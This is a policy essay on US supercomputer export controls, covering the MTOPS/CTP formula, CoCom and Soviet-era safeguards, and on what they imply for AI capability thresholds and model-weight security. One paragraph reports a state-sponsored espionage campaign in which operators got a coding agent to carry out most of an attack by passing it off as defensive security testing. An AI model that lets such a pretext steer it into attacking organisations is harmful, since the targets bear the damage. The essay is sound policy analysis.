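# Supercomputer Export Controls as a Precedent for Capability Thresholds in AI Security

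## What a performance limit is, and why computers and AI models are compared

From the Cold War into the 2000s, the United States, usually in coordination with its allies, restricted which fast computers manufacturers could sell abroad and to whom. From 1991, the rules depended mainly on a computer's theoretical speed, measured in millions of operations per second (MTOPS). Sellers had to ask the government for permission to export a computer above the limit set for the destination country, but could usually export slower ones without applying. Successive administrations raised the limits many times, and the government stopped using MTOPS in 2006.

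The United States now uses similar limits in AI policy. It restricts the sale of AI chips partly by their processing power, and in January 2025 it briefly applied a numerical limit to AI models themselves. The supercomputer rules matter here because they are the longest trial of an idea that many people now want to apply to AI. The idea is that a government or company can use a single measure of general power to decide when strict protection is needed.

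### Control by purpose and control by power

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The hard cases are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses these items under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* groups terrorism and weapons of mass destruction with military uses in its definition. According to Stanford's *Dual Use* (2021), a note for the university's researchers, whether a dual-use item needs a licence may depend on the item, the recipient, the recipient's citizenship or country, and the intended use.

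Weapons are easier to classify because their design shows their purpose. An older text of the Code of Federal Regulations distinguishes dual-use goods from items of "weapons and military related use or design", which other departments control. The Munitions List catalogues those weapons. The firearms category in an older edition excludes riflescopes that the maker did not build to military specifications, so one scope may be a munition and another sporting equipment. Missile parts are an even clearer case, because hardly anyone wants them except to build missiles.

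A fast computer gives no such sign. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for the US Congress by its research service, lists weather forecasting, climate modelling and the simulation of nuclear tests among the uses of the same class of machine. The owner can switch a computer from payroll to weapons code by loading a different program, without changing the hardware. US rules have at various times called for buyers to promise how they will use a machine and for inspectors to check afterwards, but neither measure guarantees how it will be used later.

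So the government relied instead on a computer's speed, which it could measure before the sale. A performance limit is a threshold for speed, meaning a numerical level above which a rule applies. Here, a high-performance computer (many sources say "supercomputer") is one fast enough to fall under the special export rules. The limit is also a general-capability threshold, which is based on how powerful a system is overall rather than on one dangerous use.

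A computer's speed is an imperfect proxy for the danger it poses. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the designers of the first atomic weapons used slide rules. A fast computer alone also cannot simulate a nuclear explosion, because the simulation needs codes and data that come partly from real tests, which few countries have carried out. Extra speed plausibly matters most to a state that has already tested, which can use it to improve its weapons with fewer tests, or none, and so hide its progress. A limit on speed blocks sales to that state, but it also blocks sales to a weather bureau that wants the same machine, and it allows sales to a weapons designer whose problem is small enough for a slower one. McLoughlin and Fergusson also repeat an anecdote that the F-22 fighter was designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of the power of the multiprocessor Pentium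 chips that were in mass production by the time people told the story.

### Different limits for different buyers

The limit always depended on the destination. Under 1996 rules, the government sorted countries into four tiers. The first contained close allies such as Canada, Japan and the countries of Western Europe. The second included South America and much of South-East Asia. The third included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, where officials saw a risk of weapons proliferation or of diversion to other users. The government routinely refused licences for the fourth, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

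*Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), an October rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security), shows how the performance limit varied by country tier. A licence exception lets exporters ship without applying for a licence if they certify that the sale meets the conditions. This one covered computers of up to 45,000 MTOPS for the second tier and up to 28,000 for the third. A 40,000-MTOPS machine could therefore go to Brazil under the exception, but the same machine bound for India needed its own licence.

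Other countries made computers too, so a limit that only the United States imposed would mostly have moved sales to them. Until 1994 the United States coordinated its restrictions through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949. CoCom kept a common list of goods whose export to the Eastern Bloc was controlled, and members could block one another's exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded it in 1996, is voluntary. Its members agree on lists and report certain sales, but each decides on its own licences, so one member can sell what another has refused to sell.

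Agreement among sellers is not enough if the buyer can do without them. The uncontrollable level is the performance of the best system that buyers of concern can get despite the rules. A limit below that level loses sales for the seller without keeping anything from those buyers. The level also rises as ordinary computers get faster. In 1992 a computer needed a licence if it exceeded 195 MTOPS; by 2004, on McLoughlin and Fergusson's figures, most new desktop machines ran at 6,000 to 12,000, or thirty to sixty times that limit. Clustering, which links many ordinary computers so that they work as one fast machine, raises the level further because a buyer can use permitted parts to assemble a system whose total speed is well over the limit.

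### What the limit would apply to in AI

A trained AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, describes the weights as the parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI. It also calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, because a thief who copies them benefits from all the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing.

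Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the running model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a recent and very capable example. Publication cannot be reversed in practice, and Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at that point. The best open-weight model therefore plays much the same role in AI as the best computer on the open market did in the 1990s, because any buyer can get at least that much capability.

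AI models raise almost the same difficulty about purpose as computers, because the same skill can serve attack or defence. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial coding agent from Anthropic against about thirty organisations. The agent carried out an estimated eighty to ninety per cent of the tactical work. The operators got it to cooperate by presenting the job as defensive security testing, a natural pretence because defensive work involves much the same tasks. In July 2025, for example, a Google agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and its developers repaired it before attackers could use it.

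The usual candidate for an AI equivalent of MTOPS is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. MTOPS measures speed, a rate that a computer has before anyone uses it, whereas training compute accumulates while a model is trained. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, lists speed and training compute in separate rows of its table of proposed limits. A cluster that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need a little over three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level in the American rule of January 2025. A cluster a hundred times as fast would need less than twelve days, but models trained on the two clusters would have the same training compute.

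Models trained with the same amount of compute need not be equally capable, however. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that compute thresholds falsely correlate quantities of compute with what models can do, and they cite demonstrations in which developers matched large models with far less compute. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the compute a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, the requirement falls to an eighth in two years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the resulting need to keep changing compute thresholds among the concerns about them. Training compute is still useful for an initial sorting of models, much as MTOPS distinguished a desktop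 from a Cray. But over time, models trained with any fixed amount of compute will become more capable in absolute terms and weaker by the standards of the day.

### Why some people speak of strategic assets

People who treat the most advanced AI models as more than commercial products point to what those models might do for a state. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to change the balance of power among nations by affecting military deterrence, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand its surroundings and adapt. *When the world's at stake* (2025), published in War on the Rocks, warns that China could gain military and economic superiority if it reached advanced general AI first, and that it might get there by espionage. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic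 Asset*, argue that such systems have already gone from commercial software to technologies viewed as national assets. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, conclude that their security should be the US government's responsibility and not a private business decision.

This language calls for some caution. AI companies need a great deal of capital, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some of the companies' announcements about how dangerous their own models are serve partly as publicity. But Woodward and Rogoyski also treat frontier AI as a national strategic asset because governments have begun to act as if it were one, which is firmer evidence than company statements. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. A threshold would still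 have to specify which models qualify as strategic assets.

### Limits on selling and duties to guard

Comparing computers with AI models can blur the difference between two kinds of rule. An export control limits what an owner may sell or hand over, while a security threshold sets how well an owner must guard something against theft. Export controls bind willing sellers but not thieves, who don't apply for licences. Security thresholds matter even to an owner who never intends to sell. A company might therefore have perfect export paperwork and a badly protected server.

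Supercomputer security was mostly a matter of controlling exports, because a supercomputer is a large object and its owner would notice if it were stolen. An AI model's weights are a file, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. Every copy works as well as the original, so a single security failure may be irreversible in a way that the diversion of one machine is not. Some lessons from supercomputer controls may therefore not apply to weights.

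RAND's framework for securing AI model weights has five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker, from amateurs up to the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend it to the know-how behind the weights, say it describes what an organisation would have to do if it wanted to protect a given asset against an attacker of a given strength. They don't judge which assets deserve which level. For know-how, they expect the upper two levels to involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel. They expect protecting weights to disrupt daily work less, because weights can be kept on central servers, but a company that adopted such measures too early would still face unnecessary disruption.

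A rule for matching models to levels is thus still missing. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, says that AI has "no common measuring stick" of the kind that sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories. It proposes a scale based on particular dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This in effect returns to control by purpose, with tests of what a model can do instead of inspections of what a part is for. A general-capability threshold would be easier to apply and would cover dangers nobody has yet thought to test for, but it would bring all the errors that come from measuring power instead of use.

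### What the United States abandoned in 2006

In 2006 the government stopped using MTOPS to measure computer speed, but it still required licences above a certain speed. That April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the old formula with one that measures speed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations per second adjusted for the type of machine, and set new control levels in that unit. The president had told Congress that the new formula was more accurate and easier to calculate, according to *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006), a letter from GAO, the congressional audit office.

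Similar limits now govern AI chips, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the chip rule as evidence that technical thresholds are feasible, though always imperfect. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Trump administration rescinded the January 2025 rule that limited model weights in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. This was much closer to abandoning the limit than anything that happened to the computer limits in 2006. The Commerce Department kept the underlying legal authority, however, and relied on it for the order to Anthropic thirteen months after the rescission, without publishing any criteria.

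## 1949 to 1991: from case-by-case licences to the MTOPS formula

CoCom's members began restricting computer sales to communist countries in 1958, nine years after founding the committee, according to *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025). For the next three decades, no single number determined whether a company could sell a computer to these countries. A government that wanted one of its companies to sell a restricted machine asked the committee for a one-time exception for civilian use. The members then argued about the buyer, the purpose and relations with Moscow or Beijing.

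In the disputes that Gong describes, the Americans raised the objections. At a meeting in November 1968, the British delegate proposed relaxing controls on computers that were not used in weapons or space work. The American delegate replied that communist countries might use sophisticated machines to develop nuclear weapons and deliver missiles. Britain had a financial interest, because its government was paying about half the cost of its companies' research on fast computers. In 1972 a Japanese firm suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka take some computers to Beijing as gifts. His government liked the idea but could not get CoCom's approval. By March 1975 CoCom's members had stopped treating China more harshly than the Soviet Union on 41 of 42 items, with computers the only exception.

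### Supervised sales to the Soviet Union

The Western allies kept a strict embargo on computers for the Soviet Union until 1971. Daniels (2022), in *Safeguarding Détente*, traces its end to a proposed British sale. International Computers Ltd wanted to sell two of its 1906-A machines to a physics institute at Serpukhov, which ran the world's largest proton accelerator. The Soviets preferred the CDC 6600, made by the American firm Control Data Corporation. It was about five times as fast as the British model and up to 46 times as fast as the BESM-6, the largest Soviet-built computer. In 1970 the United States refused a licence for the American machine and then vetoed the British sale in CoCom. The British prime minister, Edward Heath, raised the matter with President Nixon. The State Department favoured a supervised sale, while the Defense Department opposed any sale. In May 1971 Nixon agreed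 to the British sale, provided that Britain enforced safeguards.

Safeguards are conditions on a sale that aim to prevent or expose later military use of the machine. In March 1974 Henry Kissinger made them general policy in a secret directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 247. The directive also used a performance threshold, seventeen years before MTOPS. Officials rated computers by processing data rate (PDR), in millions of bits per second. Kissinger raised the threshold from 8 to 32, and applications above it faced special scrutiny and probable refusal. Buyers of machines above the new threshold, and of some below it, had to accept safeguards in the sales contract.

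The conditions were intrusive. For the largest computers, Western specialists visited every month and reported to their governments. Operators had to record the machine's computations and hand the records to the local US embassy, where American intelligence agencies could analyse them. Sellers limited the spare parts kept on site, so that the computer would gradually break down if they stopped supplying it. In a few cases company engineers stayed on site for years. The Soviet Union, which refused foreign nuclear inspectors until 1986, accepted all this because it wanted the computers. The sellers were less willing. International Computers spent £60,000 to £80,000 a year on the Serpukhov safeguards, and a British delegate to CoCom calculated that ten years of quarterly visits would cost more than the profit on a sale.

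Daniels gives ratings for the main Soviet orders of the period, which show how much the number decided.

| Buyer | Computer | PDR (million bits per second) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serpukhov physics institute | ICL 1906-A | 44 | Approved with safeguards, 1971 |
| Kama River truck plant | IBM 370/158 | 44 | Approved with safeguards, 1975 |
| Intourist travel agency, first request | Two IBM 370/158s | 88 | Refused, 1975 |
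| Intourist travel agency, second request | IBM 370/145 | 24.5 | Approved with safeguards, 1976 |
| Moscow weather centre | CDC Cyber 76 | 723.5 | Refused, 1977 |

Applications for the largest machines failed and those for smaller ones passed, but the limit of 32 did not decide the outcome. The Kama plant got a computer well above it. Intourist's second choice was well below it but still went through a full review, because it came with fourteen large disc drives and officials cared about storage as well as speed. In practice, officials used the rating to decide how closely to examine each application. The weather centre had as strong a civilian case as any buyer could make, since it was one of three world centres for a United Nations forecasting project, but its application failed after almost two years.

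Politics decided many of the other cases. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, describes how Control Data sold several of its Cyber computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries under Ford. Other firms won approval in those years to sell computers for air traffic control and the Kama plant. The Carter and Reagan administrations then cancelled a number of high-end sales in response to Soviet human rights policies and the invasion of Afghanistan, neither of which made the computers more useful for designing warheads.

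A second, growing worry was that selling computers also gave away the know-how behind them. The Bucy report, written for the Defense Department, warned of this in February 1976, and Daniels lists the criticism among the reasons large computer sales to the Soviet Union had ended by the late 1970s. Manufacturers found the licensing process hard to predict. Phenomenal World (2021) quotes Control Data's chief executive, William Norris, who called the Defense Department's reviews "inconsistent" and complained that they set the military and private industry against each other.

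### Personal computers and the ten fastest machines

Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed the Commerce Department's explicit approval. Personal computers made that impossible to keep up, because manufacturers all over the world were producing millions of these small machines and selling them through more dealers than anyone could watch. In January 1985 the department decontrolled the first group, including IBM's PC-XT. Goodman and colleagues write that it did so because officials had accepted that they could not control low-end machines, whatever those machines might be worth to an adversary. This was an early case of the government lifting controls because it could not enforce them, and from then on it had to separate computers worth controlling from all the others.

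Controlling exports of the most powerful computers was difficult because Japanese companies had begun to build machines that competed with the best American ones. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their exports under the Supercomputer Control Regime.

For its first seven years, the regime controlled a list of named machines, about ten of the fastest in existence. A newly developed computer came under the same controls if it exceeded 100 Mflops, or 100 million floating-point operations per second. Floating-point arithmetic handles very large and very small numbers, as physical simulations require. Sales of these machines required safeguards such as 24-hour surveillance, software that logged the computer's activity, and restrictions on who could enter the room. The United States published no regulations. Commerce officials told the few American manufacturers,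 for each sale, what counted as a supercomputer and what security the buyer had to provide.

A list of the ten fastest machines is a relative limit, because whether a machine belongs on it depends on what else is for sale. This followed the ordinary use of the word "supercomputer". Gilliam (1993), in *The Supercomputer Industry*, cites the head of Congress's technology office, who in 1983 defined supercomputers as the most powerful computers currently available. Gilliam, who worked at the National Security Agency, could find no better definition, but thought this one awkward for policy because it always requires a comparison.

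A relative limit has two advantages. When a faster machine appears, the slowest one leaves the list without anyone negotiating a new number, and the controls burden only a handful of sales. But a machine that leaves the list is no slower than before, so if it could help to design a warhead in 1985, it could still do so in 1988. A relative limit protects the seller's lead over the buyer, while an absolute limit such as 100 Mflops withholds a particular level of ability. The 1984 arrangement contained both, and they were bound to cover different machines as computers improved, because more and more new models would pass 100 Mflops without being near the ten fastest.

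Manufacturers could not read the terms, so they came to regard the decisions as arbitrary. They also suspected that Japanese companies were getting easier treatment.

### From a list to a number

The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 required the department to define a supercomputer. That December, the department proposed a threshold of 160 Mflops and a standard formula for measuring performance. According to Goodman and colleagues, 160 Mflops was the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, which entered service in 1976. Industry objected that the threshold was too low. In January 1990 the department responded with three thresholds, at 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, each tied to a level of safeguards that depended mainly on the destination. It also promised to review the thresholds every year.

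Neither proposal became final, because the agreement with Japan needed revising. Several European firms seemed ready to enter the market, and the agreement did not bind them. Relations with the Eastern Bloc were also improving, and manufacturers wanted looser controls. In November 1990 President Bush called for better multilateral controls on fast computers, and American and Japanese officials negotiated from March to June 1991.

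The result was a threshold of 195 MTOPS. The two governments stopped identifying machines by name, and each gained 30 days to review the other's licence applications. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) announced the outcome on 7 June and said the purpose was to prevent nuclear and missile proliferation. Buyers in countries of concern, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would face strict safeguards or refusal. Procedures became simpler for Western Europe and Japan, where most American supercomputers went. Bush later gave Congress a longer list of reasons for the controls, including codebreaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare.

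The 195 MTOPS threshold therefore mainly triggered supervision. Under regulations of May 1992, sales between the United States and Japan had no controls, close allies such as Britain and France had minimal requirements, and South Korea and Sweden needed a safeguards plan. Some other buyers also needed a certificate from their own government. Applications from countries such as Iran would generally fail. Slower computers were controlled too. Until 1993, ordinary controls started at 12.5 MTOPS, according to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*.

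The new unit, MTOPS, came from a formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP), which CoCom's members adopted in June 1990 as part of a wider reform of their controls. The United States and Japan used the unit in their June 1991 definition of a supercomputer. The Commerce Department published the formula and the definition in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, on 6 February 1992. Histories therefore variously date the measure to 1990, 1991 and 1992. The published rule defined a supercomputer as a machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more. The Bureau of Export Administration restated this threshold in *Computers* (1994), when it raised the figure.

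### How to calculate a rating

The formula rates hardware from its specifications, without running any program. The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) sets it out in full, and the coefficients below were in force in October 2001. The calculation starts from the computing element, typically one arithmetic unit inside a processor, and has three steps.

**Rate.** Take the time *t*, in microseconds, that the element needs for one operation. A floating-point unit gets the better of its addition and multiplication speeds:

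R = the larger of 1/t(add) and 1/t(multiply)

For a unit that handles only whole numbers, the rate is a third of its addition speed, R = 1/(3 × t(add)), and for a simple logic unit it is a third of its logic speed. If a unit can finish an operation every clock cycle once its pipeline is full, the formula uses that faster rate. A processor that can add and multiply in the same cycle counts as two elements.

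**Word length.** Multiply the rate by an adjustment for the number of bits, WL, in the numbers that the element handles:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

The adjustment equals 1 for 64-bit numbers, two thirds for 32-bit numbers and one half for 16-bit numbers. The result, TP, is the theoretical performance of one element. If the element can work at several word lengths, the highest TP is used.

**Combination.** Rank the elements from fastest to slowest and add them up, with a discount on every one after the first:

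CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

When the elements share memory, every C is 0.75. When they have separate memories and exchange data over channels, the discount grows with the number of elements.

| Position of the element | C with fast channels |
|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 |
| 65th to 256th | 0.45 |
| Beyond the 256th | 0.30 |

If an element's channels carry fewer than 20 megabytes per second in total, C shrinks further in proportion, so 10 megabytes per second halves it. This reduction does not apply to the 2nd to 12th elements if they rate above 50 MTOPS.

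Consider an invented processor with a 100-megahertz clock, so that each cycle lasts 0.01 microseconds. In every cycle it can perform one 64-bit floating-point addition, one 64-bit floating-point multiplication and one 32-bit whole-number addition. It therefore has three elements. The floating-point adder has a rate of 1/0.01 = 100 and a word-length adjustment of 1, so its TP is 100. The multiplier also scores 100. The whole-number unit has a rate of 1/(3 × 0.01) = 33.3, and two thirds of that is 22.2. The three share a memory, so:

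CTP = 100 + 0.75 × 100 + 0.75 × 22.2 = 191.7 MTOPS

This chip would have fallen just below the 1991 definition of a supercomputer. Two of them in one box with a common memory would be rated at 100 + 0.75 × (100 + 100 + 100 + 22.2 + 22.2), or 358 MTOPS. If each chip had its own memory and specially designed hardware joined them, the rating would be 191.7 + 0.75 × 191.7, or 335 MTOPS. If a customer bought two separate machines and connected them over an office network, the formula would not combine their ratings, so each would still be rated at 191.7 MTOPS and neither would count as a supercomputer.

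The discounts matter more for large parallel machines. Suppose a machine has 1,024 elements of 50 MTOPS each, with separate memories and fast channels. The elements add up to 51,200 MTOPS, but the formula gives about 18,000. With channels of 10 megabytes per second, it gives about 9,000.

### What the rating left out

Engineers knew that processors often sit idle waiting for data, and the formula partly accounted for this in small machines. Where slow elements shared a single path to memory that only one could use at a time, the coefficient fell to 0.75 divided by the number of elements sharing the path. Four such elements of 30 MTOPS each had a combined rating of about 47 MTOPS under this provision, compared with 97.5 without it. The provision applied only up to 194 MTOPS, just below the old supercomputer threshold of 195. Above that level, memory speed did not affect the rating of a shared-memory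 machine.

The formula treated connections almost as roughly. It gave a channel of 20 megabytes per second the same coefficient as one ten times as fast, and it ignored the delay before a message arrived. It also left out storage, although disc drives had been enough to trigger a full review of Intourist's modest IBM computer.

The CTP formula's largest omission was software. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, a joint paper by American and Russian specialists, gave the example of Intel's parallel computers. Most of the hardware consisted of ordinary commercial parts, but Intel had spent hundreds of person-years learning how to manage it. Without Intel's system software, they wrote, the hardware was "all but useless". Its CTP was the same with or without that software.

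The computer designer Gordon Bell attacked the CTP formula in May 1991, while it was still only a proposal in the United States. In *If you like pointless exercises*, he argued that CTP had no physical meaning and that no machine could deliver it. He expected it to overrate some computers and underrate others, at random, relative to their performance on real programs. He thought the older PDR acceptable if the government insisted on one number, because a tester could check it by experiment. He also pointed out that a computer performing fast logical operations on 16-bit data could rate as highly as one doing 64-bit scientific arithmetic.

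Bell was chief scientist of a computer company and had an interest in looser rules, but his arithmetic is correct. In the 2001 text, a 16-bit logical operation is weighted by a third for its type and a half for its length, so six of them equal one 64-bit floating-point operation. Whether this is a defect depends on what the government fears. Codebreaking relies heavily on logical and whole-number operations, and a rating in Mflops would have missed a machine built for it. CoCom's formula could rate such machines on the same scale as scientific ones, and slow computers on the same scale as fast ones. Goodman and colleagues give this as the difference between MTOPS and the Mflops of the earlier proposals.

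Bell's alternative was to use standard test programs, one or two for each kind of work that the government wanted to restrict, such as weapons calculations or decryption. This would have tracked danger more closely, but it would have suited a licensing office badly because a test result depends on the program, the software that translates it for the machine, and the skill of whoever runs it. Sellers normally tune such tests to get a high score, but an exporter facing a threshold wants a low one and could easily get it by running the test inefficiently. A foreign weapons laboratory could also spend years improving its own software after the sale.

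CTP avoided these problems by estimating the hardware's best possible performance from facts the manufacturer had already put in writing. The official text called for the shortest execution times that the manufacturer certified, and if a brochure said that two units worked at the same time, the calculation had to assume that they did. A clerk could check the calculation, two governments could reach the same answer, and an exporter could work out whether a machine exceeded the threshold before signing a contract. Knowing this in advance mattered to American companies after seven years of unpublished terms, and at first they seemed pleased with the 1991 agreement.

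The MTOPS formula did not measure quite the right thing, and the threshold was too low almost immediately. Bell noted that powerful workstations and microprocessors were already close to the range of 200 to 1,500 MTOPS. Official findings that the measure was no longer valid came only at the end of the decade.

### Evidence that the controls worked

Goodman and colleagues judged the Cold War controls on fast computers "effective beyond reasonable expectations" because they knew of few cases in which a country of concern had secretly obtained a Western supercomputer and put it to use. The Commerce Department paid for the study, but *Building on the Basics* also concludes that by 1995 the export of certain computers could no longer be controlled effectively, so the researchers were not simply pleasing a sponsor.

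Soviet computing lagged far behind American computing. The CIA estimated that in 1970 Soviet factories built about 800 computers and American companies 16,000. The best-known Eastern Bloc project, Ryad, copied IBM's System/360 and never caught up with it. At the start of the 1990s, according to the US-Russian paper, the Soviet chip industry still could not reliably mass-produce circuits with features finer than 1.5 microns, or make a processor as dense as Intel's 386, which had been on the market since the mid-1980s.

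It is much harder to say how much of this lag the controls caused. Goodman, Levin and colleagues attribute it mainly to the cumbersome Soviet political and economic system and a weak technical base, both of which would have held the industry back even under free trade. Soviet authorities added to the isolation by forbidding designers to use Western components. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a thesis on the 1960s, likewise concludes that policies on both sides maintained and widened the gap. The lag is consistent with effective controls, but it does not measure their effect because there is no way to observe the same period without CoCom.

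The scarcity of known diversions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because successful smuggling leaves few traces. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* lists mainframes, industrial computers and supercomputers smuggled during the CoCom years, and argues that members overlooked most evasions involving truly strategic technology. One of its main cases, a 1983 diversion, involved a VAX, a powerful minicomputer well short of the ten fastest machines, so the case is consistent with the 1995 study's narrower claim about supercomputers. The Soviets also obtained technology through legal trade. Leese (2023) argues in *Cold War Computer Arms Race* that cooperation during détente itself gave them access to dual-use technology, above all computers.

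Keeping computers out also did not necessarily prevent the work they were wanted for. The Soviet Union remained a nuclear superpower throughout. Its scientists worked hard on mathematical methods that made up for slow machines, and the 1994 paper, written by Russians, describes this effort as very successful for high-priority work. One of its authors, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at the nuclear weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, so he had professional pride at stake but was also in a position to know. The controls probably made Soviet weapons work slower and more expensive, and may have kept some kinds of calculation out of reach, but no source here shows that they stopped a particular weapon.

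Whatever success the controls had also depended on how supercomputers were built and maintained. A few companies in two or three countries made them in small numbers, so a licensing office could follow every sale. The machines used custom parts that were hard to replace, and they needed the maker's engineers to keep them running. By the early 1990s, a growing share of the world's computing power came from commercial microprocessors, which manufacturers made by the hundred thousand. Sellers outside the CoCom countries stocked them, and hundreds could fit in a suitcase, as Goodman, Levin and colleagues observed.

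## 1993 to 1996: a test for where the limit should be

By early 1993 the 195 MTOPS limit had begun to cover workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers and designers used. Silicon Graphics, a Californian manufacturer, was already building models above the limit. When President Clinton visited the company that winter, an employee challenged him to raise it. The rules now treated her firm as a supercomputer company, and some of its sales needed safeguards that officials had devised for a handful of very large machines.

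The 12.5 MTOPS limit for ordinary licensing was even more out of date. An Intel 486 processor had about that rating, and according to Tech Insider, a serious amateur could buy a machine with one for roughly $1,000. Over six weeks, an alliance of thirteen computer companies, including Apple, IBM and Cray Research, sent a series of chief executives to Washington. They warned that tens of thousands of new machines would ship before the end of the year and that licence applications would overwhelm the Commerce Department. The chairman of Silicon Graphics raised the matter over lunch with Clinton, who sent his aides a note telling them to be bolder.

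On 29 September 1993 the administration announced that it would raise the licensing limit to 194 MTOPS immediately, ask CoCom to accept a limit of 500, and define a supercomputer as a machine of 2,000 MTOPS or more. The lobbyists had asked for the 194 and 2,000 figures.

The United States could not change the supercomputer definition alone, because its 1991 agreement with Japan had set the 195 figure. The two governments opened talks in October and agreed on 1,500 in December, and the Commerce Department put the new figure into its regulations in February 1994. The threshold had risen almost eightfold in thirty months. A year later the administration began another review. Goodman and colleagues found that, despite much argument, these rounds had produced neither the data nor the method needed to defend any particular number.

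In their own study, they tried to supply the method. A working group chaired by the National Security Council wanted advice in time for new talks with Japan later in 1995, and the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored the work at Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control.

### Three premises and two bounds

The authors asked what would have to be true for any limit on computer speed to make sense, and arrived at three premises:

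1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers. Without them, nobody can solve these problems, or can solve them only in a badly degraded form.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue such work.
3. High-performance computers have features that make effective control possible.

There is no reason to have a limit if either of the first two premises is false, and if the third is false, a limit may be justified but can't be enforced. The first premise rests on the assumptions that speed matters most in a computer and that one number, such as CTP, can express it. The second involves more than computing skill, since a country that can design an advanced fighter gains little if it has no factory able to build one. The third rests on the assumption that the countries in question have no other supplier.

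The premises become a test once they are expressed in MTOPS. The third gives a lower bound, L, and the first gives an upper bound, U:

L = the performance of the best uncontrollable computer, or of the best computer that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher

U = the lowest performance above L that an important military use needs

A limit between L and U satisfies both premises. If the limit is below L, the government burdens exporters and loses credibility by trying to stop sales it cannot prevent. If it is above U, the government allows the export of a military capability that it could have withheld.

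U depends on L, which makes the test more forgiving than it looks. Whenever the uncontrollable level overtakes a military use, that use drops out of the calculation and U rises to the next one. A valid range can therefore exist for years while the limit protects fewer and fewer uses. The paper reported that this was happening, and that the regime was still viable but becoming less effective.

Goodman and colleagues treated the second premise as a condition for using the test, not as part of its arithmetic. They left foreign-policy officials and the intelligence agencies to judge whether it was true.

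### Which computers were past controlling

The study acknowledged that "uncontrollable" has no sharp definition, because it depends on how much money and trouble a government will tolerate. It used several signs to judge whether a machine could be controlled. A small machine is easier to move than a large one that needs liquid cooling and its own power supply. A maker that sells directly knows its customers, while one that sells through dealers may not. Machines are also harder to track when more of them are sold, though companies' estimates of how many they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Price mattered because university and corporate departments could buy a machine costing less than about half a million dollars on their own authority. Makers also lose track of old machines when they are resold.

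The most troublesome sign was scalability, meaning that the owner can add power after the sale. The workstation companies had begun to sell symmetric multiprocessors, computers in which several processors share one memory. The owner could upgrade one by switching it off, inserting more processor boards and switching it on again. In 1994 Silicon Graphics charged $128,000 for a two-processor version of its PowerChallenge and $1.2 million for the full eighteen-processor version. A buyer could import a small model well under the limit and add processors later without telling anyone. Goodman and colleagues treated the Silicon Graphics Challenge series and the Cray CS6400, a similar machine, as the most powerful uncontrollable computers of mid-1995.

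The study also assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after its first shipment, once enough units are in use and a second-hand market has formed. This made short forecasts fairly safe, because the machines that would set L in 1997 were already on sale in 1995. The study put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and forecast about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. It also forecast more than 16,000 before the end of the decade, but that figure depended on products that did not yet exist.

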